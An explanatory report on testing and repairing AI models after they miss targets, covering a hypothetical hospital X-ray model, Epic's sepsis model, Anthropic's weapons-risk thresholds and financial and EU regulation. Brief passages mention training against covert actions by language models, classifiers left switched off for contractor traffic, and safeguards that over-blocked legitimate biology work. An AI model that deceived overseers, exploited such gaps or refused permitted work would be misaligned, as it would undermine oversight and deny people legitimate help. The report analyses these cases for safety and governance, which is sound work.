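| Recalibrate the scores | Probabilities that are consistently too high or too low | Labelled local cases; the ranking stays as it was |
| Collect data and retrain | Poor ranking of images that the training data lacked | Months of labelling, and a new version that may do worse elsewhere |
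| Replace the model | Faults that the supplier can't or won't repair | A new purchase, and every test from the beginning |

Changing the threshold is the quickest repair to the model. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of the portable images without pneumonia, and the scores of sick and healthy patients both follow bell curves of equal width. Lowering the threshold enough to cut the miss rate from 11% to 3% would then raise the false-alarm rate to about 27%. False alarms on the portable machines would rise from 1.4 to 3.8 a day, or about 19 more for each extra case found.

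Many doctors would accept that trade for very ill patients. But if the model also wrongly flags 10% of the other healthy images, the whole hospital would have about 20 false alarms a day, above its limit of 18. The board would have to raise that limit openly. The bell curves are also an assumption, so the hospital would still have to test the new threshold on new cases.

Recalibration changes the scores so that, among images scored at 20%, about 20% really show pneumonia. If only the frequency of the disease has changed, the correction is simple. Let $p$ be the old probability, $q$ the corrected one, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the old and new shares of images that show pneumonia. Then

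$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

If a quarter of portable images showed pneumonia instead of a tenth, the last factor would be 3, and a score of 4% would become 11%. A hospital that flags everything above 10% would now flag that image. The correction keeps the images in the same order, so it brings the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as a lower threshold. Unlike a lower threshold, it also gives doctors probabilities they can use as they are. If the portable machine also changes how pneumonia looks, the formula gives wrong answers.

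### Whether retraining works

A supplier can retrain a model on labelled images from the condition where it failed, or use a special training method meant to help the model cope with conditions it has never seen. The evidence for these special methods was discouraging for a long time.

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of tests for comparing such methods fairly. One of its datasets contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model trains on all but one of these styles and is then tested on the one left out. When ordinary training had the same network and the same amount of tuning, no special method beat it by more than about one percentage point on average. Koh and colleagues also found that the special methods of the time left large performance gaps on their real shifts. In the ImageNet comparison by Taori and colleagues, training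 on larger and more varied data helped most, though it did not always help.

The tests may partly explain the disappointing results. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argued in 2025 that shortcuts still work on most of the leading tests. A method that removes shortcuts gains little on such a test and may even score worse. DomainBed's results therefore don't prove that these methods are useless, but a supplier who offers one has to show that it helps with the hospital's particular shift.

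Recent results for language models are more encouraging. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested training against covert actions, and its effects seemed to carry over to very different tasks. But training can also make a model better at one thing and worse at another. For example, Li and colleagues' image model got better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but less accurate on images that had changed only in appearance.

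The hospital has an easier problem than the one in DomainBed, because it already has labelled portable images. The failed test produced 400 pneumonia cases and about 3,600 images without pneumonia. The supplier can train on these images now that the test is finished. The new version would then have a reasonable chance of doing better on portable images, but it could also do worse on the fixed scanners, so it has to pass the other tests again too.

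### The hospital's plan

The portable test ended on 31 March 2027, and the plan takes effect the next day.

| Part | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Shortfall | The model missed 44 of 400 pneumonia cases on the portable machines, against a target of at most 5% |
| Owner | The head of radiology |
| Interim safeguard | From 1 April 2027, a radiologist reads all 16 daily portable images without the model, and the second reader checks them |
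| Check on the safeguard | Someone outside the department counts the portable images that still went through the model each week; the count must be zero |
| Remedy | The supplier retrains the model on the old portable images and delivers a new version by 30 November 2027 |
| Closing criterion | At most 22 misses in 630 new portable cases, with false alarms on at most 10% of the other portable images; the new version also meets its targets on the other tests |
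| Deadline | 31 May 2028 |
| Escalation | If a date slips or the safeguard lapses, the owner tells the medical director within two working days; a second slip goes to the board |
| Remaining risk | Only the board may accept it, in writing and with an expiry date |

The criterion of 630 cases assumes that the retrained model will miss about 3% of cases, which would give it an 80% chance of passing. The upper confidence bound on the miss rate is just below 5% with 22 misses and above 5% with 23, so the test ends at the 23rd miss.

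Collecting the 630 pneumonia cases will take about 13 months at about 1.6 cases a day. The hospital can start immediately, storing and labelling new images while the supplier works, and will have about 390 cases by the end of November. If the retrained model still missed 11%, it would reach its 23rd miss after about 210 of those cases, so the hospital would learn within days of delivery that the remedy had failed. The hospital could confirm that a model was good only after testing it on all 630 cases.

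The restriction stays in place for all 13 months. If each reading takes three minutes, a radiologist spends 48 minutes a day on them, or about 315 hours in total. Most hospitals could tolerate this, and some might make the arrangement permanent instead of paying for a retrained model.

Pooling data with three other hospitals of the same size would be faster, taking about 14 weeks to collect the 630 cases. All four would need the same make of portable machine, the same version and setting of the model, and the same instructions for labelling. But the hospital would contribute only about 158 of the cases. If the model missed five of those, the upper bound on the miss rate for this hospital alone would be about 6.5%. To rely on the pooled result, the hospital would have to assume that its patients resemble the others', and it should look at each site's results separately before accepting that.

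The board has the final say on the remaining risk because the head of radiology needs the extra reader's time for other work and the supplier wants the model back in use. Suppose the retest ends with 25 misses in 630, a measured miss rate of 4%. The model would probably be good enough, but it would not have met the criterion. If the board decided to use it anyway with a stronger second check, it would have to record that it accepted a risk, not that the model passed.

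Radiologists also keep reading the new scanner's images without the model. A second test of the same version should require 97.5% confidence, because the model has already had one chance to pass. If the true miss rate is the measured 4%, the model would need about 3,500 new cases to have an 80% chance of passing, and collecting them would take nearly a year. The hospital instead asks the supplier to include images from the new scanner in the retraining. If the new version's true miss rate is 3%, nine weeks of new cases should be enough.

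### The Epic sepsis model

Repairing a model can take a long time, as it did for one used by hundreds of US hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score is high.

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, covering nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had stated, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis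 and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Much of the difference came from what each side counted as a success. The Michigan team left out scores given after a doctor had intervened, because an alert at that point adds no new information. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but that its definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic's figures may therefore have been correct but of little use to a hospital judging whether the model would help.

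Michigan's result also doesn't apply everywhere. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, independent tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. These patterns suggest possible causes but don't show which ones a hospital would have to address.

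Epic released a second version in 2022 with three changes. It replaced a simple statistical formula with a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, and hospitals could adjust it to their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic also changed the definition of sepsis used in training to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of infection and failing organs.

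*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) was the first large independent test of the second version at several sites. It covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. All four had adjusted the model to their past patients, and the researchers tested it on new data from patients who arrived after the switch. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

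| Site | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The study can't show which of Epic's changes caused the improvement, because no site tested the new version without local adjustment.

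Each hospital needs its own test. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

Epic advises against relying on its sepsis model's scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all patients with sepsis. A hospital that wrote its target without mentioning the first hour could believe its model caught far more cases than it did.

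False alarms also remain a problem. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeated alerts reduces the work but doesn't make the alerts more accurate. The study didn't measure whether the new version saves lives.

A model that is already in use can also affect the outcomes it is tested against. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors order antibiotics and cultures, and an alert may prompt them to do so. This could make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common after the switch than before it, which is some reassurance.

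Epic has more recently responded to criticism by emphasising local adjustment. In 2026, after a review of many studies again found large differences between hospitals, a spokesperson told the journalist Vaidya that most of those studies had tested first-generation models. The spokesperson also pointed to the study at four health systems and said Epic already advises customers to test and adjust its models locally.

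Releasing a better version doesn't protect patients in hospitals that keep the old one. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version for live predictions, while more than 100 still used the first. Each organisation still using the first version needs its own plan, with an interim safeguard and a date for switching to the second.

### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

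The AI developer Anthropic has had to decide what to do when its tests couldn't show whether a model was dangerous. The hospital faces the same kind of decision with its new scanner, although the possible harm in Anthropic's case is far greater.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that company policy requires the protections either when a model reaches a capability threshold or when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. In the terms used for the hospital, an unsettled result counts as a failure until someone shows otherwise. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer and its customers instead of on possible victims.

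The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around them. To make theft harder, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model. Because the model is so large, copying it at that speed would take a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice. Anthropic said it might relax the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold.

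Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Anthropic's disclosure that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms contractors use to rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and record-keeping, so the usual reviews could not have revealed the gap.

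Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations for dangerous biological content. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. These numbers are small, but they depend on how well the model recognised dangerous content. A written safeguard therefore needs a regular check that it is running everywhere, so the hospital's plan requires a weekly count of portable images that still reach the model being tested.

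Broad safeguards also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the model's safeguards in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. The model still refuses to help with work that could serve both good and bad purposes, such as virology and toxicology.

By then, Anthropic was using two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September,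 again with some uncertainty.

Later that month, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way, releasing it with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

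Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the test results behind the decision, and they are mixed. In one exercise, teams worked on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

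Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it, and doubts that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The question about numbers matters because outsiders could see how close each model came if Anthropic had announced that a feasibility score of, say, 6 out of 10 would count as crossing the threshold. Expert judgement may still be the best method available, since one score is unlikely to show whether a model can replace a rare specialist.

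*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but notes that the decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It estimates that people received two to ten times the resources the model did on one automated task, so the test may have underestimated the model. It also criticises Anthropic for not disclosing any outside assessment of chemical and biological risks before release, although the company had given outsiders access to assess other kinds of risk.

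The model's developer thus chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided whether to release the model. The hospital avoids this because its board, not the supplier, decides when the model may read portable images again. For Anthropic, an outside group with access to the unpublished results could play a similar role.

### Signs that a plan is failing

Testing the repaired model on the images used to repair it is the easiest mistake to recognise. Suppose the supplier trains the new version on the hospital's 400 old portable cases and reports four misses among them. The miss rate appears to have fallen from 11% to 1%, with an upper bound of 2.3%, but the model may have memorised the images. The same problem is less obvious when a patient from the old test returns to hospital and appears in the new one, or when someone uses the new test images to choose the alert threshold. The four health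 systems that tested Epic's second version avoided this by adjusting the model on past patients and testing it on later ones.

A target that becomes easier to meet during the plan is also a warning sign, even when there is a reasonable explanation. Anthropic reworded its higher threshold in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one is reached only if a model could do the work of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among its policy changes, and the company describes the new wording as a clarification.

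The new wording appears to set a higher bar. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but it also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Outsiders can't tell whether the earlier wording would have led to a different verdict. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its verdict under both wordings whenever it changes the wording. The hospital does something similar by keeping the original target and result on record.

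Repeated extensions are harder to judge, because some plans are slow for good reasons. The hospital's retest takes 13 months even if everything goes well. Intermediate figures help to distinguish a slow plan from a stalled one. The hospital should collect about 146 new portable cases every three months. If it has only 60 after the first three months, the owner has to find out whether the wards are using the machines less or nobody is labelling the images. The board may reasonably extend the deadline if the wards are using the machines less, but a shortage of radiologists to label images calls for more staff.

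The plan allows one extension, which needs the board's approval and a new date. If the hospital misses that date too, the board removes portable images from the model's operating conditions and records the plan as ending in withdrawal. Radiologists continue to read the 16 images a day, but the hospital now budgets for their time as a permanent cost.

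## What regulators and standards require when a model falls short

The hypothetical hospital chose its own 5% target and decided what would happen if the model missed it. Banks, device makers and AI developers also answer to regulators. Most of these regulators let the organisation set its own target. They differ on whether an outsider sees the target before testing and on what the organisation must do if the model misses it.

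### US banking guidance

In April 2026, the three US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. The guidance covers credit scores and other statistical models, including those a bank buys from a supplier. The bank decides how thoroughly to test each model based on its purpose and how much business relies on it.

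The tests the regulators mention include out-of-sample tests, which use cases the developers left out, and out-of-time tests, a simple kind of OOD test that uses cases from a different period. The 2011 guidance also asked for tests with extreme inputs, but the new list of testing activities omits them.

Each bank sets its own performance thresholds. If a model makes material errors or keeps deviating beyond those thresholds, "model adjustment, recalibration, or redevelopment may be warranted". Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of new borrowers will default, and the bank sets its threshold at 3%. If 4% default quarter after quarter, the bank should consider those three remedies. A second bank with the same model and the same default rate, but a threshold of 5%, would still be within its threshold.

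The older guidance was firmer, stating that banks should act when they found evidence of poor performance. It also called for "early warning" measures, similar to what this field calls key risk indicators, for models whose predictions take years to check.

SR 26-2 is also not enforceable. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to national banks, states that regulators won't criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if a bank breaks the law or lends unsafely because it managed its models poorly. The first bank could therefore ignore several bad quarters without breaching SR 26-2, but it might face action once the losses threatened its soundness.

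The regulators are more specific about using a model before it has been validated. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the regulators suggest telling the people affected about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Similarly, the hospital has radiologists read every image from the new scanner until the model has passed.

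The largest gap is that SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that used an agent like the online shop's to handle customers' refunds would have to rely on its general risk management to decide how to test the agent. The OCC announced that the regulators would soon ask for information about how banks use such systems.

### A voluntary framework for financial firms

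The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, published in February 2026, covers some of what SR 26-2 leaves out. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, produced it with contributions from more than 100 financial organisations. It is meant for banks, insurers, investment firms and their suppliers, though Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) notes that adoption is voluntary.

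The framework has 230 control objectives, each describing something a firm should have in place. A firm first works out how far it has adopted AI. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains that 21 objectives apply to a firm at the first of four stages, and all 230 to a firm that uses AI throughout its business. KPMG helped to write the framework and sells services for implementing it.

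The objectives follow the structure of NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The main testing and mitigation tasks fall under its sub-categories.

| Task | NIST sub-category | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the risk tolerance | Map 1.5 | A documented decision on how much risk the organisation accepts |
| OOD testing | Measure 2.5 | Evidence that the system is valid and reliable, and a record of how far its results apply beyond the conditions of its development |
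| Stress testing | Measure 2.6 | Evidence that the remaining risk is within tolerance and that the system can fail safely, especially outside what it was built to handle |
| Tracking indicators | Measure 3.1 | People and methods for following known and new risks over time |
| Writing a mitigation plan | Manage 1.3 | A documented response to each high-priority risk, which may be to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept it |
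| Withdrawing a model | Manage 2.4 | A way to override or switch off a system that isn't working as intended, and someone responsible for doing so |

NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, so a firm has to set every number itself. NIST's suggestions for carrying out Measure 2.6, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Measure 2.6*, include stress-testing a system under likely scenarios, such as concept drift or heavy load, and beyond its known limitations. NIST also suggests recreating the conditions of past incidents and near misses, and recording the range of conditions in which the system has failed safely.

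For examples of evidence, firms can consult the framework's reference guide, which runs to more than 400 pages, according to Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. According to KPMG, the guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective. The examples are illustrative, and following them doesn't guarantee that a regulator will be satisfied. Judging by the hospital's records, a useful file might contain a target dated before the test, results for each condition with the exact model version, weekly counts against the amber and red limits, and a mitigation plan with its closing result.

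US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, one of the framework's main references, with SR 26-2 two months after the framework came out. A firm that used the framework to show that it was following their guidance should check its work against SR 26-2.

### Singapore, Canada and the United Kingdom

Singapore's central bank took a broader approach than the US regulators. Its guidelines of 7 October 2026 apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including generative AI and agents. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they take effect in two stages. Firms should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert lists oversight and risk management systems in the first stage and controls over a model's life cycle in the second.

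The later date probably matters more for testing. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists evaluation and testing, monitoring, and change management among the life-cycle controls in the November 2025 draft. If the final version keeps that division, firms have two years to meet the testing expectations. Boards would have to set the risk appetite a year earlier, which is the order the hospital followed.

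The draft also covered models that firms buy. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, it proposed that firms test a supplier's AI for their own use and with their own data, and do extra testing if the supplier discloses too little. Such testing would be useful in a case like the hospital's, where the supplier's tests on fixed scanners could not have revealed the problem with portable images.

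Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may adapt the guidelines to their own level of risk. Breaking a guideline from Singapore's central bank isn't an offence, but the bank can consider a breach when it judges how risky a firm is. That gives the guidelines more weight than SR 26-2. The central bank plans to consult firms in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

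Canada's guideline on model risk, E-23, applies from 1 May 2027 to federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies, and expressly covers AI. Each institution sets its own criteria for acceptable performance, monitors its models against them and escalates problems.

The UK's equivalent, SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. If a model performs badly, the bank should consider correcting the model's outputs or restricting its use, and should report exceptions to senior managers. Like E-23, SS1/23 sets out what supervisors expect and is not itself a law. Supervisors can raise weaknesses with a bank and use their other powers if the bank doesn't deal with them.

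### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a binding law, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to set a threshold before testing. These systems include those that score people's credit or sort job applications, as well as AI in products such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is the deployer.

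Under Article 9, providers must test a system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Article 10 requires data that reflects the places and settings in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

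None of these articles contains a number, and the Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold. Whether a threshold applies to the measured rate or to its upper confidence bound could decide whether a model passes. On the new scanner, the hospital's model missed 4% of cases, with an upper bound of 6.0%, so it would meet a 5% threshold on the measured rate but not on the bound. A provider that wants to avoid a dispute should write down which one its threshold applies to.

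After a system is on sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as people use it. If the provider has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system under Article 20, and must tell deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. These rules are much stricter than the US banking guidance, under which a remedy "may be warranted".

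Deployers, such as the hospital, have duties too. Suppose the hospital were in the EU, these rules already applied, and the supplier's instructions allowed any type of X-ray machine. Once the hospital had reason to think that the 11% miss rate endangered patients, Article 26 would require it to tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the system. The Act doesn't specify whether suspending the model only for portable images would be enough. Switching it off everywhere could also harm patients, so the hospital should ask the authority before relying on the narrower suspension.

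If the instructions allowed only fixed scanners, the hospital would have been using the model outside its intended purpose. The supplier could then point out that it never promised a 5% miss rate on portable images. Stating the operating conditions clearly therefore also helps settle who is responsible.

A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. But the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

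### The most capable general models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if it was trained using more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so.

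Commitment 4 of the code covers how developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, a developer that signs the code defines tiers in advance, based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Developers must use tiers for four kinds of risk, including help with chemical or biological weapons and with cyberattacks. For other risks, they may use a different criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

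The developer then adds a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, weaker-than-expected safeguards and later improvements to the model. For example, if a tier starts at a score of 60% on a test of hacking skills and the developer thinks better tools could add 10 points after release, it would treat a score of 50% as reaching the tier. Even that margin could be too small, since a change of set-up alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

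If the risk is acceptable, the developer may proceed. If it isn't, or soon won't be, the developer must take appropriate measures, such as strengthening safeguards, restricting access, withdrawing the model or not releasing it. The developer must then reassess the risk before proceeding.

The requirement for measurable tiers goes beyond companies' voluntary frameworks, which rarely state limits in numbers. But each developer still chooses its tiers and margin, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Office receives the developer's framework and its report on each model, so it can question a tier that looks too high.

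Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that hasn't signed has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties have bound every such developer since 2 August 2025, with a transition until August 2027 for models already on the market by that date. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

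### Updates to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can examine a developer's pass mark before the developer uses it. A company that significantly changes a medical device normally needs new permission to sell it, which is awkward for AI models that improve with more data. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

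The FDA's guidance, finalised for AI devices in December 2024, recommends that a company describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The explanation of development and testing should include the test data, performance measures, statistical methods and acceptance criteria, which are the results an update has to achieve.

If an update fails its criteria, the company records the failure and doesn't release the update under the plan. Suppose the hospital's supplier had an approved plan to extend its model to portable machines, with the same criterion as the hospital's mitigation plan. The supplier could release a retrained model only if the model missed at most 22 of the 630 pneumonia cases and met the other criteria. The supplier couldn't raise the limit to 25 without returning to the FDA.

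The guidance isn't binding, but an approved plan becomes part of the permission to sell the device. If a company makes a significant change that its plan doesn't allow, it needs new permission before it can legally sell the changed device.

These plans control updates but don't address faults in the version already in use. When the retrained model fails, the hospital still has the old one, with its 11% miss rate on portable images. Other FDA rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries, and some malfunctions, corrections and recalls, but patients still depend on the hospital to stop using the old version for portable images.

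Similarly, the AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale, if the provider planned those changes and included them in the original assessment.

### Who should choose the threshold

The main argument for letting firms set their own thresholds is that the right number depends on how they use the model. Another hospital might have twice as many pneumonia cases as the one in the example, and a second reader who catches only 80% of the model's misses. Under a national limit of 5%, the model and the reader there could both miss 0.4 cases a day, four times what the first hospital tolerates. A limit of 1.25% would protect the second hospital's patients but force the first to reject models that are safe enough for its own patients.

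ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, made a related argument in its response to Singapore's draft. It asked the central bank to judge AI by its use and impact, and warned that prescriptive rules might quickly become obsolete as language models and agents develop. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 supports that warning.

ASIFMA's members have an interest in lighter rules, and some of the association's requests would weaken testing. For example, it proposed that firms be allowed to move AI from a small pilot to full use before they finish testing it, arguing that low-risk uses may not need every test. That is reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings, but it would also give firms a reason to classify more of their tools as low-risk.

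In the same response, ASIFMA asked for examples of monitoring measures and a tighter definition of the draft's phrase "full range of real-world conditions". It also asked whether "stress testing" referred to a system's capacity or to how it behaves under pressure. A bank could show that its credit model handles a million applications an hour without learning whether the scores remain accurate in a recession. Regulators can clarify such terms without setting numerical targets.

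Research on regulation offers qualified support for giving companies discretion. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer studied rules that require companies to plan for risks but let them decide how. Using cases from food safety, industrial safety and pollution, they concluded that such rules can work well when companies differ greatly and regulators find it hard to measure results. They also found that these rules make it less clear what counts as compliance.

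Discretion lets a firm pick a target it already meets. Evidence from banking supports this worry. Since 2007, many German banks have used their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and lower estimates let a bank hold less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2022) compared these estimates with actual defaults, using data on individual loans. It found that banks systematically understated the risk, especially those with more to gain from doing so.

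Those banks were choosing estimates rather than pass marks, and they benefited unusually directly from low estimates, but a company that wants to launch a model has a similar reason to prefer a lenient target. Supervisors had to approve the banks' models before the banks could use them, yet comparing the estimates with actual defaults still exposed the problem. A regulator that approves a target should therefore also check later results.

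Regulators can sometimes set the number themselves. The FDA does so for certain continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar. When a monitor shows less than 70 milligrams per decilitre, the share of its readings within 15 milligrams per decilitre of a blood test must exceed 85%, measured at the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound. This works because all the monitors measure the same thing and a blood test provides an agreed answer. Chest X-ray models come closer to these conditions than agents do, although hospitals would still differ in their patients and second readers.

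For uses that vary more, the FDA's change plans look like the best compromise. The company proposes a target that suits its product, and someone with no interest in the sale examines it before the results are known. But a large bank may have hundreds of models, and no regulator could examine every target in advance. Regulators could limit such reviews to the models that can do the most harm and set general rules for the rest. Those rules could require firms to derive the target from a stated tolerance, fix it before testing, report a confidence bound and use an independent reviewer. The AI Act already requires thresholds set in advance, but it lets providers choose how to derive them and what confidence level to use.

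### The rules compared

| Instrument | Who it is for | Testing | Who sets the threshold | After a miss | Legal force and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, US | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; excludes generative AI and agents | May include out-of-sample and out-of-time tests | The bank | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" | Not enforceable; April 2026 |
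| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, US | Financial firms and their suppliers | Follows NIST's sub-categories, which include safe failure beyond known limits | The firm | A documented response, and a way to switch the system off | Voluntary; February 2026 |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | All financial institutions, all AI | In proportion to risk; the draft included tests of suppliers' AI on the firm's own data | The firm, within its board's risk appetite | The draft called for monitoring and incident response | Guidelines that can affect supervision; October 2027 and October 2028 |
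| E-23, Canada | Federally regulated financial institutions | Validation and monitoring in proportion to risk | The institution | Escalation and correction | Supervisory expectation; May 2027 |
| SS1/23, UK | Banks with approved internal capital models | Performance tests and independent validation | The bank | Corrected outputs, restricted use or escalation | Supervisory expectation; May 2024 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems, EU | Providers and deployers | Tests against thresholds defined in advance; accuracy and robustness | The provider | If the system breaks the Act's requirements: correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Binding, with fines; December 2027 and August 2028 |
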